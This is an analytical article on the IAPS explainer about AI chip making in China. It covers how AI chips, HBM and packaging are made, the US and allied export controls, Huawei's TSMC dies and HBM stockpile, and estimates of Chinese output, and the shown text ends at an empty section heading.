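# The IAPS explainer "Introduction to AI Chip Making in China" and estimates of China's AI chip output

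## What the explainer is and how an AI chip is made

*Introduction to AI chip making in China*, by Erich Grunewald and Christopher Phenicie, explains how companies make the processors that train and run AI systems, and describes China's attempt to make them without foreign suppliers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on the risks of advanced AI, published it on 14 December 2023. Grunewald was an associate researcher there and Phenicie was an independent researcher. In October 2022, the United States had banned exports to China of AI chips above a performance threshold and restricted Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. Japan and the Netherlands also limited exports of chipmaking machinery in 2023.

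The explainer's stated aims are to introduce newcomers to Chinese AI chips and the export controls, and to give forecasters a reference for predicting China's ability to produce such chips at home. Grunewald wrote the questions for *Chinese AI Chips*, a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, and shared the explainer with its entrants.

Grunewald and Phenicie argue that Chinese chip output matters for AI governance because developers need tens of thousands of AI chips to build a frontier system. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, then the leading language model, on about 25,000. If Chinese developers cannot legally buy the best foreign chips, the quantity and quality of domestic chips will affect how capable Chinese AI becomes. They also affect whether the export controls achieve their goals and whether anyone tries to smuggle chips into China on a large scale.

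Most of the explainer describes the technology, and the later estimates make little sense without that background. The explainer does not give the number of AI chips China makes. It also has no estimates of Huawei's production of Ascend AI chips, the advanced capacity of China's leading contract chipmaker (SMIC), or China's output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Grunewald's figures for these three date from 2026. Some of them are in *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), which Grunewald wrote with Raghav Akula for the online magazine AI Frontiers.

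### Dies, chips, accelerators and servers

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a group of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. An AI chip is specialised for training AI models or running them (inference). Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many mathematical operations in parallel. Google's Tensor Processing Units are more specialised than GPUs and are built around the array arithmetic used in deep learning.

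People use the word "chip" loosely, as Epoch AI, a research group, points out in its 2026 comparison of Huawei with Nvidia. It can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package, which can hold several dies. Nvidia's H100 has one processor die and five or six working stacks of memory, depending on the version. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two processor dies and eight stacks. A million processor dies made for the 910C are therefore enough for 500,000 finished chips, minus losses in packaging, and that is the number to compare with sales of the H100.

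The chip maker builds the package into a device called an accelerator. Four to eight accelerators usually go into a server, along with a central processor, more memory, networking and cooling. Grunewald and Phenicie compare the chip in size to a postage stamp, the accelerator to an elongated hardcover book and the server to two pieces of carry-on luggage. Customers typically buy servers, but the explainer and most later estimates count chips.

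### Process nodes, density and yield

Chips compute with transistors, tiny electrical switches, and chipmakers have spent decades fitting more of them onto the same area. Each generation of manufacturing is called a process node and named in nanometres. The names once gave the size of real features on the chip but no longer do; 3 nm transistors, for example, have parts 5 nm wide. Grunewald and Phenicie suggest reading node names as generation labels, like "4G" or "5G". Flat transistors stopped working well at small sizes, so manufacturers moved to a raised fin design (the FinFET) at around the 22 to 14 nm nodes. Samsung then introduced a successor at 3 nm, the gate-all-around transistor, in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel the current flows through. These shapes matter for policy because some export controls refer to them explicitly.

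Transistor density, in millions per square millimetre, is a better basis for comparing manufacturers than node labels such as "7 nm". The most advanced process of late 2023, made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates contract chipmaking, had an estimated density of 216 million. Epoch AI gives 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips and 113 million for N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production in 2026. Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7 nm node in one passage and a 5–7 nm equivalent in another, which shows how imprecise the labels are.

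Even density is only a rough guide to an AI chip's quality. It varies with the kind of circuit, and most of the improvement in AI chips has come from better architecture. Grunewald and Phenicie cite Nvidia's estimate that shrinking transistors made inference 2.5 times faster over a decade, while changes in architecture, such as using less precise numbers, made it 400 times faster. In a second estimate in the explainer, which holds numerical precision fixed, the gains are much closer, at 4.9 times from shrinking transistors and 7.2 times from architecture.

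Yield is the share of dies, or of finished packages, that work. At a yield of 80%, one die in five is defective. Yield starts low on a new process and improves as engineers find the causes of failure, and yields can differ widely between companies at the same node. Samsung's first 3 nm process reportedly began at 10–20%, compared with 60–80% for TSMC's.

Large dies suffer more from defects than small ones. Suppose that flaws fall at random across the silicon, with an average of D per square millimetre, and that a single flaw ruins a die. A die of area A then survives with probability

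Y = e^(−D × A)

so yield falls exponentially as area grows. Epoch AI works through an example with the processor of a Huawei phone, which measures 137 mm². If 70% of those dies work, D comes to about 0.0026, and an 800 mm² die from the same production line would have a yield of only 12%. Nearly six times as many of the small dies fit on the same area, too. Put together, the same quantity of silicon gives roughly 30 times as many working phone dies as working large ones.

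The 70% is an assumption made for the example, and manufacturers can rescue some flawed dies by switching off the damaged part, so real yields may not follow the curve closely. Still, Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason Huawei moved to smaller dies, from two of about 665 mm² each in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² each in the Ascend 950, its 2026 flagship. At the defect density from the phone example, the yield would be about 35% for the smaller die and about 18% for the larger.

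### Design, fabrication and packaging

An AI chip starts as a list of requirements. Engineers turn these into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to translate the model into a physical layout. They license some ready-made blocks, called IP cores, and simulate and check the design before manufacturing. For a cutting-edge chip, this takes a year or longer. Most design firms, including Nvidia, own no factories and hand the layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Designers tailor the chip to one of the foundry's manufacturing processes, using a kit of technical data the foundry provides, so a firm that loses access to its foundry cannot just send the same files to another.

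The foundry works on wafers, polished discs of very pure silicon that are typically 300 mm across, and uses a set of photomasks as stencils for the layout. A machine deposits a thin layer of material on the wafer and covers it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a photomask onto the photoresist, and a developer then removes parts of the photoresist to leave a pattern of gaps. Etching removes the material under the gaps, and a wash takes off the remaining photoresist, leaving only the patterned layer. The foundry repeats these steps with new layers and new masks until the transistors are complete. Along the way, it implants other substances to change the silicon's electrical properties, polishes the surface flat and cleans off residue. It then builds the metal wiring between the transistors in much the same way.

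The whole process has hundreds of steps, almost all automated, and a contaminant or faulty machine at any step can cause defects. Factories process each wafer as a unit, which lets them make trillions of transistors in a short time. This is also why the industry measures a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month.

Finished wafers usually go to a different plant for packaging. Machines there cut the wafers into dies, test the dies, enclose the good ones in a protective covering and test them again at extreme temperatures and voltages. Packaging used to mainly provide protection and connectors, but for AI chips the plant also has to join processor and memory. It places them side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring. Nvidia relies on TSMC's version of this technique, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

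Splitting a processor into several smaller dies and joining them in one package can raise yield, shorten connections and let the manufacturer use the expensive process only for the parts that need it, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, an adaptation of the explainer's chapter on manufacturing. It also makes the package more complicated. Packaging has its own yield, separate from that of the dies, and a failure at this stage can waste several good dies and the memory attached to them.

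### Deep and extreme ultraviolet light

The lithography machine largely determines how fine a pattern the foundry can print, because light of a shorter wavelength can form smaller features. Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm, and the best of these, immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML can make them, and developing them took about three decades and billions of dollars. China had none when the explainer appeared. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) describes Chinese companies as still lacking EUV and largely lacking immersion DUV. It mentions reports of partial Chinese EUV prototypes, which are most likely far from being reliable tools.

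A foundry that has only DUV machines can print finer patterns than a single exposure allows by using several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. It divides a dense pattern between two or more photomasks. The first might print every second line, and the next the lines in between. Each extra pass requires more machine time and processing, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. Each pass must also line up almost perfectly with the one before, which adds another chance of defects. Grunewald and Akula identify the same two drawbacks, slower production and higher defect rates.

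How far a foundry can push this depends partly on economics. Grunewald and Phenicie considered EUV crucial below 5 nm. At 5 nm, they thought high-volume production with DUV alone might be possible, but with substantially lower yield. A process can therefore reach volume production while giving far fewer good dies from the same factory than you would expect from its node name.

### High-bandwidth memory

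AI chips often sit idle waiting for data because processors have sped up much faster than the memory that supplies them, a mismatch that engineers call the memory wall. Ordinary working memory, or DRAM, makes this worse because it sits on separate chips elsewhere on the circuit board and connects to the processor through relatively narrow channels. To make HBM, a manufacturer stacks several DRAM dies, connects them with vertical wires called through-silicon vias, and puts a die at the bottom to handle communication with the processor. The packaging plant then sets the stack on the interposer next to the processor, where thousands of short connections can carry data at once.

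The processor and HBM usually come from different companies and are joined only during packaging. A package designed for eight HBM stacks needs all eight, so a firm that runs short has to leave working processor dies in storage. Grunewald and Akula call HBM "effectively mandatory" for high-performance AI accelerators.

A designer can avoid HBM by accepting slower memory. Epoch AI infers, partly from a purported photograph of the chip, that Huawei did this with the Ascend 950PR, a version of the 950 for the stage of inference that depends least on memory speed. The 950PR has the same 128 GB of memory as the 910C, with half the bandwidth. But it is a different product for a narrower job, and it doesn't help Huawei use a stock of 910C dies that lack HBM.

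### From wafers to finished chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three inputs to an AI chip: processor wafers, HBM and advanced packaging. A shortage of any one can hold back production. An estimate of output begins with the wafers. Let W be the number of wafers that a foundry processes for a given chip over some period, N the number of dies that fit on each wafer, and Y the die yield. The number of good dies, G, is

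G = W × N × Y

Now let each finished chip need k processor dies and m stacks of HBM, let M be the number of stacks available, and let P be the packaging yield. The number of finished chips, C, is

C = min(G/k, M/m) × P

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets. Whichever input gives the smaller quantity is the binding constraint. If that is memory, a foundry that doubles W adds to the pile of unused dies and leaves C where it was. If packaging plants are short of capacity, the number of chips they can handle goes into the brackets as a third quantity.

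Estimating each of these inputs takes some judgement. W should cover only the wafers used for AI chips, since a foundry may use the same process for phone processors. M has to include stockpiled and smuggled stacks as well as new ones. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished Ascend chip, so some wafers started in one year become chips the next. An error in W or Y directly changes C when the supply of dies limits output, but may not affect C when the supply of memory does.

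To add up different kinds of chip, analysts multiply the number of each by its computing speed relative to a reference chip. If the reference is Nvidia's H100, the total is in H100-equivalents. This total is based on rated speed, and two chips with the same rating can perform quite differently if their memory bandwidth or software differs.

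## What the explainer said about China in December 2023

Grunewald and Phenicie assess China on five inputs that a chip industry needs: design software and licensed circuit blocks, machinery and materials, technical knowledge, skilled people, and money. Much of their caution comes from the breadth of the task. China was trying to reproduce in one country a supply chain that, for an Nvidia chip, includes companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany.

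### Foundries, machines, memory and software

Chinese firms could already design good AI chips. Huawei's Ascend 910, announced in 2019, and the BR100, which the Chinese designer Biren announced in 2022, were in some respects competitive with Nvidia's A100. On one benchmark, a Biren server handled 14,000 language-model queries a second, compared with 12,000 to 19,000 for A100 servers, though the model tested was about a thousand times smaller than GPT-3. But both companies relied on foreign foundries to make their chips, and the October 2022 export controls stopped them from doing so.

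That left SMIC, whose best process, N+2, was in the 7 nm class and reached volume production in 2023. (SMIC calls its 14 nm generation N and counts later processes from it, as a SemiAnalysis analyst explained in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*.) TSMC had reached the same stage in 2018, Samsung in 2019 and Intel in 2021. The five-year gap with TSMC agrees with ITIF's assessment of China's position in advanced processor manufacturing, in *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024).

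SMIC was also much smaller than TSMC, with 5.3% of the world foundry market in early 2023 compared with TSMC's 60.1%. Grunewald and Phenicie note that SMIC's share of advanced production alone would be substantially lower. China's other large foundry, Hua Hong, held 3.0% of the market and reported revenue only from processes of 55 nm and older.

Grunewald and Phenicie called lithography "a critical bottleneck". They thought SMIC, which made its 7 nm chips with imported DUV machines, might reach 5 nm the same way, but with lower yields. The only Chinese lithography company they knew of, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was planning a machine for 28 nm production. They did not expect smuggling to help much, because the machines are bulky, few in number and hard to run without the maker's support.

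"Introduction to AI Chip Making in China" was more positive about other equipment, reporting that the Chinese firms Naura and AMEC had made substantial advances in deposition, etching and cleaning. It also described packaging as a relative strength. China had 22% of the world's packaging plants, although Taiwanese companies dominated the advanced packaging that AI chips need.

The explainer covers memory much more briefly. As of 2022, China's leading DRAM maker, CXMT, could manufacture DDR4, a type that other companies had first mass-produced in 2014. Grunewald and Phenicie do not say that CXMT made any HBM. They mention that Huawei's new phone contained memory from the South Korean company SK Hynix, probably from a stockpile, since SK Hynix had stopped selling to Huawei. In hindsight, the explainer's largest omission is that it doesn't describe memory as a limit on how many AI chips China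 could make.

Three Western firms (Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA) had more than 80% of the Chinese market for chip design software. The Chinese supplier Empyrean claimed its tools could handle 7 nm designs, and Huawei claimed its own could handle 14 nm and above. China's dependence on Western design software was probably less serious than its dependence on foreign lithography machines, because designers can sometimes pirate software.

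The state had put tens of billions of dollars into chips through its "Big Fund", including $2 billion for CXMT in October 2023, and reportedly planned a further $41 billion. But some of the earlier spending had gone to corruption and waste, and Grunewald and Phenicie were unsure how much more money the leading companies could put to good use. They considered experienced people harder to get than money, citing an estimate that about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for leading equipment makers abroad and that very few of them returned.

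### The export controls of 2022 and 2023

The US rules of October 2022 banned exports of powerful AI chips to China. They also barred foreign foundries from making these chips for Chinese customers, on the legal basis that the foundries use American tools, and restricted the equipment and software that Chinese foundries would need to make advanced chips themselves.

The equipment rules define an advanced processor chip as one made at a 16 nm node or below, or one with non-planar transistors (the FinFET and its successors). Chips made with N+2 fall well within this definition. Advanced DRAM is memory with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features on the die) of 18 nm or less.

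Most of the equipment rules depend on who will use a machine and what for. According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an October 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American supplier could not ship to a factory it knew was making advanced chips, or to a chip factory whose node it did not know. It could often still sell the same machine to a factory making older chips. This matters because many of the same tools can make both older and advanced chips. Industry sources told CSIS that a foundry moving from 14 nm to 10 nm or below can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its tools.

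The United States revised both sets of rules in October 2023. Under the original test for chips, a chip was banned only if it exceeded a limit on computing power and also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia had slowed the links and gone on selling. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer Wars*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describe the replacement. It drops the test of link speed and relies on a score:

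total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The limit on the score is 4,800. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A second limit applies to the score divided by the die's area, so that a seller can't avoid the first limit by offering many small, efficient chips.

The US restrictions on lithography built on other countries' rules. An international export-control agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had covered EUV machines since 2019. Japan announced restrictions in May 2023 that covered Nikon's immersion DUV machines, and the Netherlands restricted ASML's best immersion models in June. The Dutch rule applies to machines that can align successive layers to within 1.5 nm, the precision on which multi-patterning depends. In October the United States extended the restrictions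 to machines that can align layers to within 2.4 nm, including the ASML model that TSMC, Intel and SMIC had used for 7 nm chips. It claimed authority over these Dutch machines because they contain some American technology.

But the extension applied only to advanced factories. SMIC could still buy the same model for its other sites, and Patel and colleagues thought a motivated buyer would move the machines. China had also had plenty of warning. CSIS cites customs data showing that it imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

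Grunewald and Phenicie list whether the controls would work among the open problems that good forecasts could help to solve. They note that cutting Chinese firms off from foreign suppliers gives those firms a reason to develop their own. They are also unsure what "restricted" would mean in practice, since a manufacturer might be able to ship a machine with software that limits its performance. The controls they describe did not yet cover sales of HBM, which the United States restricted in December 2024.

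### How other analysts read the same evidence

Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) were less reserved in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, also for SemiAnalysis. In August 2023 Huawei had launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor that SMIC made on N+2, and they took it as proof that the controls were failing. They dismissed rumours of a 10% yield and judged that SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. They calculated that this would produce more than 10 million working processor dies of the H100's size a year, even if only half the dies worked.

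That yield looks generous for such a large die. Their own sources put SMIC's defect density at about 0.14, which the industry normally quotes per square centimetre. The yield formula in the previous section then gives about 33% for an 800 mm² die, which would mean six or seven million dies. Patel, Ahmad and Xie also expected SMIC to need about two more years before it could make any large AI dies.

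In October, SemiAnalysis put N+2 capacity at close to 20,000 wafers a month, "enough for millions of accelerators". The same month, CSIS cited an industry source who said that SMIC was processing 35,000 wafers a month on all its FinFET lines and using about a third of that capacity, or roughly 12,000 wafers, for 7 nm. CSIS's sources put the yield at about 50%, compared with 76% for TSMC's early 7 nm production in 2017.

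CSIS called the phone chip "a legitimate breakthrough", though it was behind the world's best. It was also weaker evidence against the 2022 controls than it first appeared, because SMIC had been developing N+2 since at least early 2020 and had bought much of its equipment before the controls existed. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm factory needs. Still, CSIS thought SMIC would probably reach 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm before long, which could produce perhaps 10 million AI chips a year. CSIS and IAPS therefore disagreed much more about SMIC's progress to date than about its future.

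Both calculations multiply the number of wafers by dies per wafer and yield. Neither accounts for whether China could get enough HBM to turn the dies into finished chips. SemiAnalysis separately reported that Chinese buyers had stockpiled millions of units of HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung in 2023, and it thought CXMT was rapidly approaching the ability to make its own.

Actual sales of Chinese AI chips were still on a very different scale. TrendForce's *China Continues to Enhance AI Chip Self-Sufficiency* (2023), published two days before the explainer, mentions that the internet company Baidu had ordered more than a thousand of Huawei's new Ascend 910B chips that year, for about 200 servers. Grunewald and Phenicie discuss only the original 910. They recommend CSIS and SemiAnalysis as further reading but don't include any of the capacity figures. The omission is understandable, since estimates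 from a single month ranged from 12,000 to 20,000 wafers, but it left forecasters without a starting point for the number that mattered most.

### The 18 forecasting questions

Grunewald and Phenicie end with 18 forecasting questions, which they published on Metaculus. They wanted each question to capture some aspect of China's ability to make AI chips at scale, to be largely uncorrelated with the others, and to have an outcome that nobody could reasonably dispute.

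The questions cover lithography machines, process nodes, stock-market values, market shares, and sales between China and the rest of the world. None is about memory or how many AI chips China will make. The second criterion was also hard to meet. For example, one question is whether a Chinese firm will market an immersion DUV machine, and the next is whether a factory will use one in volume production.

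That second question has a deadline of the end of 2027. In September 2025, the 26 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production anywhere* (2023) put the chance of a yes at 80%. (ArFi is the industry's abbreviation for immersion DUV.) That month Fudzilla (2025), citing the Financial Times, said Chinese machines were unlikely to be properly used in mass production before 2027.

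Then in July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, summarising reporting by The Information, said that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass-producing immersion machines. The company was aiming for about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers. A day later, a Reuters reporter, citing a single unnamed source, identified it as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company that had taken in teams from several lithography start-ups (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). The explainer does not mention this company. SMEE has also made progress. It claims to source more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines within China and to be moving them into volume production, according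 to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

The Metaculus question requires a factory to use a machine in volume production, so deliveries alone would not resolve it. A machine that works at 28 nm may also not be precise enough for 7 nm. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 as the year of the first viable Chinese machine capable of 7 nm work. He adds that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use, so a foundry with Chinese machines would still depend on foreign photoresist.

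Such late dates are less absurd than they can seem next to the July news, because five machines in a year are a long way from commercial scale. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, contrasts that news with a June forecast by the AI Futures Project, which expected Chinese immersion DUV at commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. The dates also depend heavily on the method. One approach, in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, takes the 27 to 30 years that the world industry needed to get from its first DUV tools to 7 nm production, and applies those gaps to SMEE's milestones. This may be too pessimistic, since China is following a path that others have already worked out.

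Forecasters gave a surprisingly high 85% chance on Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023). Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines until after 2030, which would leave only a couple of years before the question's deadline.

Another question is whether a Chinese factory will reach volume production at 5 nm or below before 2030. Patel and colleagues had predicted that SMIC would make a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026. They estimated that doing without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55–60% but the total cost of processing a wafer by only about 20%, not counting any loss of yield. GZERO Media's *China's powered-up chips*, again citing the Financial Times, reported that SMIC was preparing to mass-produce 5 nm phone chips for Huawei.

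SMIC later put a new process, N+3, into mass production, but sources disagree about whether it counts as 5 nm. Patel and colleagues had expected N+3 to exceed 130 million transistors per square millimetre, but Epoch AI estimates 113 million. SMIC's next process, N+4, should reach 137 million, and Huawei will probably use it for an AI chip due in late 2028. A question about a node name fails the third criterion because reasonable people can dispute the outcome.

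The density question avoids that problem, at least in principle. It asks whether a Chinese factory will have a process with more than 150 million transistors per square millimetre by 2027. On Epoch AI's figures, both N+3 and N+4 fall short. But Huawei's roadmap gives 155 million for its 2025 phone chip, before any stacking, and 238 million for the 2026 model, a figure that includes two bonded layers of circuitry over the same area. The gap between 113 and 155 million probably comes from different ways of measuring density. Whoever resolves the question will have to choose a measure and decide whether to count stacked layers.

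Two of the questions were about how many wafers SMIC would ship in each quarter of 2024 and how much it would earn from 300 mm wafers that year. Both are easy to resolve from company reports, but the answers reveal little about AI chips. The first uses 200 mm equivalents, so a 300 mm wafer adds 2.25 to the total whether it carries 7 nm processors or much older products.

The listing question has a similar weakness, since a company can go public without making many chips. In December 2024, the 13 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Biren or Moore Threads be publicly traded before 2028?* gave Moore Threads, another Chinese AI chip designer, a 44% chance and Biren a 37% chance.

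Grunewald and Phenicie wrote no question about Cambricon, which has since become one of the most important Chinese AI chip designers. They mention it only in a footnote, as a company that had largely focused on chips for phones, cars and other uses outside data centres. They wrote that it did "not quite seem to be living up to initial expectations". Its share price had fallen 40% in real terms since its 2020 listing, and a founding investor had just sold a stake worth $200 million. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that by June 2026 TrendForce was naming Cambricon alongside Huawei as a leader of the domestic suppliers. TrendForce expected those suppliers' share of China's AI server market to rise from 46% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, and the share of Nvidia and other foreign companies to fall from 34% to 21%.

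## How memory became the main limit, 2024 to 2025

Grunewald and Phenicie wrote in 2023 that the export controls had cut Chinese AI chip designers off from foreign foundries. By late 2024 it was clear that Huawei had evaded the controls by using front companies to order Ascend dies from TSMC. Huawei ended up with millions of these dies. It also had access to a large stock of South Korean memory, which ran short before the dies did.

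### The dies from TSMC

Early estimates of how much Huawei had obtained from TSMC were far too low. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers from TSMC through other Chinese chip designers, which they considered a low volume compared with the tens of thousands SMIC had processed for Huawei. In March 2025, government officials quoted in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* put the total at more than 2 million dies. That September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) raised the estimate to more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

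CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 dies of this size, so 2.9 million working dies would take at least 36,000 wafers. Its industry sources put SMIC's yield on the same die at about 20%, or 16 good dies per wafer. To match TSMC's contribution at that yield, SMIC would have needed roughly 180,000 wafers, or nine months of its entire 7 nm capacity at the time.

These totals are based on anonymous officials and SemiAnalysis's own research, so they could be far from the true numbers. The origin of the dies is more certain. Notebookcheck reports that specialists took a 910C apart and found a TSMC die packaged with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the specialists had examined the same die in October 2024, and that the company had since stopped making and selling it.

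In November 2024, the United States ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a broader rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Rule.

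Until then, foundries had official guidance to be suspicious of a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A customer could order a die with just under that many transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. Some contracts also barred foundries from studying the customer's design file. The new rule reverses the burden of proof by presuming that any processor die made at a 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip, wherever the foundry sends it.

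A foundry can overcome this presumption in three ways. First, the designer can be one that the US government trusts: either one of 33 named companies, such as Nvidia and Apple, or a firm based in Taiwan or certain other countries whose orders the foundry reports to the Bureau. Second, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China, and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Third, an approved packaging company can attest to the same thing. A die as large as the 910B's would reach 30 billion transistors at a density of only 45 million per square millimetre, well below that of a 7 nm process, so an accurate count would put it over the limit.

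Foundries had to comply with the rule from 31 January 2025. Since 13 April 2026, a designer not on the list of named companies must also have applied to join the list, and its temporary status lapses 180 days after it applies. CSIS thought the rule would probably stop Huawei from using TSMC, but warned that an approved designer might be tempted to act as a go-between. Patel and colleagues believed Huawei was still using shell companies to have its network switches and data-centre processors made at TSMC. If so, that frees capacity at SMIC for Ascend chips.

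Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. If the rest of the 2025 chips were 910Bs, the two years' shipments contain 2.0 to 2.2 million working dies. If a quarter of dies were lost in packaging, the rate CSIS's sources gave for the 910C, Huawei would have needed 2.6 to 3.0 million, about as many as in the TSMC stock.

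SMIC made some of the dies, and Patel and colleagues expected the stock to last until about mid-2026. But Huawei could have shipped nearly as many chips in those two years even if SMIC had made no dies, so the shipments are poor evidence of domestic production. Shipments of the Ascend 950 should be better evidence, because Epoch AI expects that chip to depend much more heavily on SMIC.

### The December 2024 memory controls

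The 2022 and 2023 controls had left most sales of HBM to China legal. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted them through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The test is

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

and the rule covers any stack that scores above 2. Every HBM stack then in production did. The Bureau chose density over plain bandwidth so that a chip designer couldn't escape the rule by using a larger number of smaller stacks. Samsung and SK Hynix have to comply because they make their memory with American tools.

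An exception for stacks that score below 3.3 lets American and allied companies send them to trusted packaging plants. According to CSIS, HBM2, which dates from 2016, could still go to China under tight conditions that rule out AI chips, but HBM2E and everything newer could not. Patel and colleagues place the limit one generation higher, above HBM2E. The difference matters because Huawei uses HBM2E, with four stacks in a 910B and eight in a 910C, according to Wang's *Mapping China's HBM Advances*. The text of the rule supports CSIS's reading, since a threshold of 2 covers every stack in production.

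The rule does not cover HBM that is already in a package with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, a chip with HBM3 that it had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. Grunewald and Akula write in AI Frontiers that several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this gap by attaching Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove it. The companies' revenues have since returned to normal, which leads SemiAnalysis to think this trade has stopped. This is reasonable evidence that those companies have stopped, but it doesn't rule out similar sales by others.

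The same package of rules restricted machinery for making HBM, including advanced tools for the vertical connections between layers. Under these rules, the United States claimed authority over foreign machines that contain even one chip made with American technology, which in practice means nearly all of them. But the rules exempted companies in 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan, on the understanding that the exempted countries have similar controls of their own.

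Allied controls are narrower than US controls and come later. Japanese and Dutch firms can still sell older immersion DUV machines to China. Patel and colleagues say that when the United States adds a restriction, Japan and the Netherlands often match it six months later or not at all, and Chinese factories place rush orders in the meantime. Grunewald and Akula point out that Japanese law also gives the government less power to block sales to a particular company.

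That last weakness matters most for CXMT, the company with the best chance of replacing Korean HBM. Alongside the December rules, the United States added 140 companies, but not CXMT, to its Entity List of foreign firms that American suppliers can't serve without a special licence. CSIS cites an unconfirmed report that the Japanese government argued forcefully against listing CXMT. Grunewald and Akula also attribute the omission to Japanese lobbying, on behalf of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China. The Commerce Department reportedly considered listing CXMT in 2025, but by February 2026 it appeared to have shelved the idea. Legis1 reports that in July 2026 members of Congress were still frustrated about a stalled Entity List.

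As long as CXMT is not listed, restrictions on it depend partly on whether its memory counts as advanced, which the United States has had trouble defining. According to Patel and colleagues, a new way of calculating half-pitch in 2023 moved CXMT's process from just inside the limit to just outside it. The December 2024 rule replaced half-pitch with measures of cell size and memory density. Six weeks later the Bureau had to change the numbers because they came from a theoretical industry roadmap and did not cover some of the memory that factories made.

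CXMT reportedly began acquiring HBM equipment in February 2024, and Wang thinks it has enough to keep going through 2026 or 2027. The controls still hurt it in other ways. For example, American toolmakers had to withdraw the maintenance staff they kept at its factories.

### Thirteen million stacks

Chinese buyers had plenty of notice, because the press reported in the summer of 2024 that HBM controls were coming, and exporters did not have to comply until 31 December, four weeks after the announcement. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in all, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, which supplied 7 million of those in the last four weeks. Grunewald and Akula give the same total but divide it into 6 million stacks that Huawei and Baidu bought from Samsung beforehand and the 7 million from the last four weeks. Their figure is probably not independent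 confirmation, as they rely on SemiAnalysis elsewhere in their article.

At eight stacks per chip, the whole stockpile would be enough for

13,000,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

This is an upper limit. If a quarter of the chips fail in packaging, the number falls to about 1.2 million. Some of the memory also went into 910Bs or to other companies.

The estimate can be checked against Huawei's shipments. The chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 hold roughly 8 to 9 million stacks, based on the figures above. Assuming the same packaging losses, Huawei would have used 10.5 to 12 million stacks to make them. That would leave little of the 13 million at the end of 2025, when Patel and colleagues expected China's foreign HBM to run out.

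### Estimates of output in 2025

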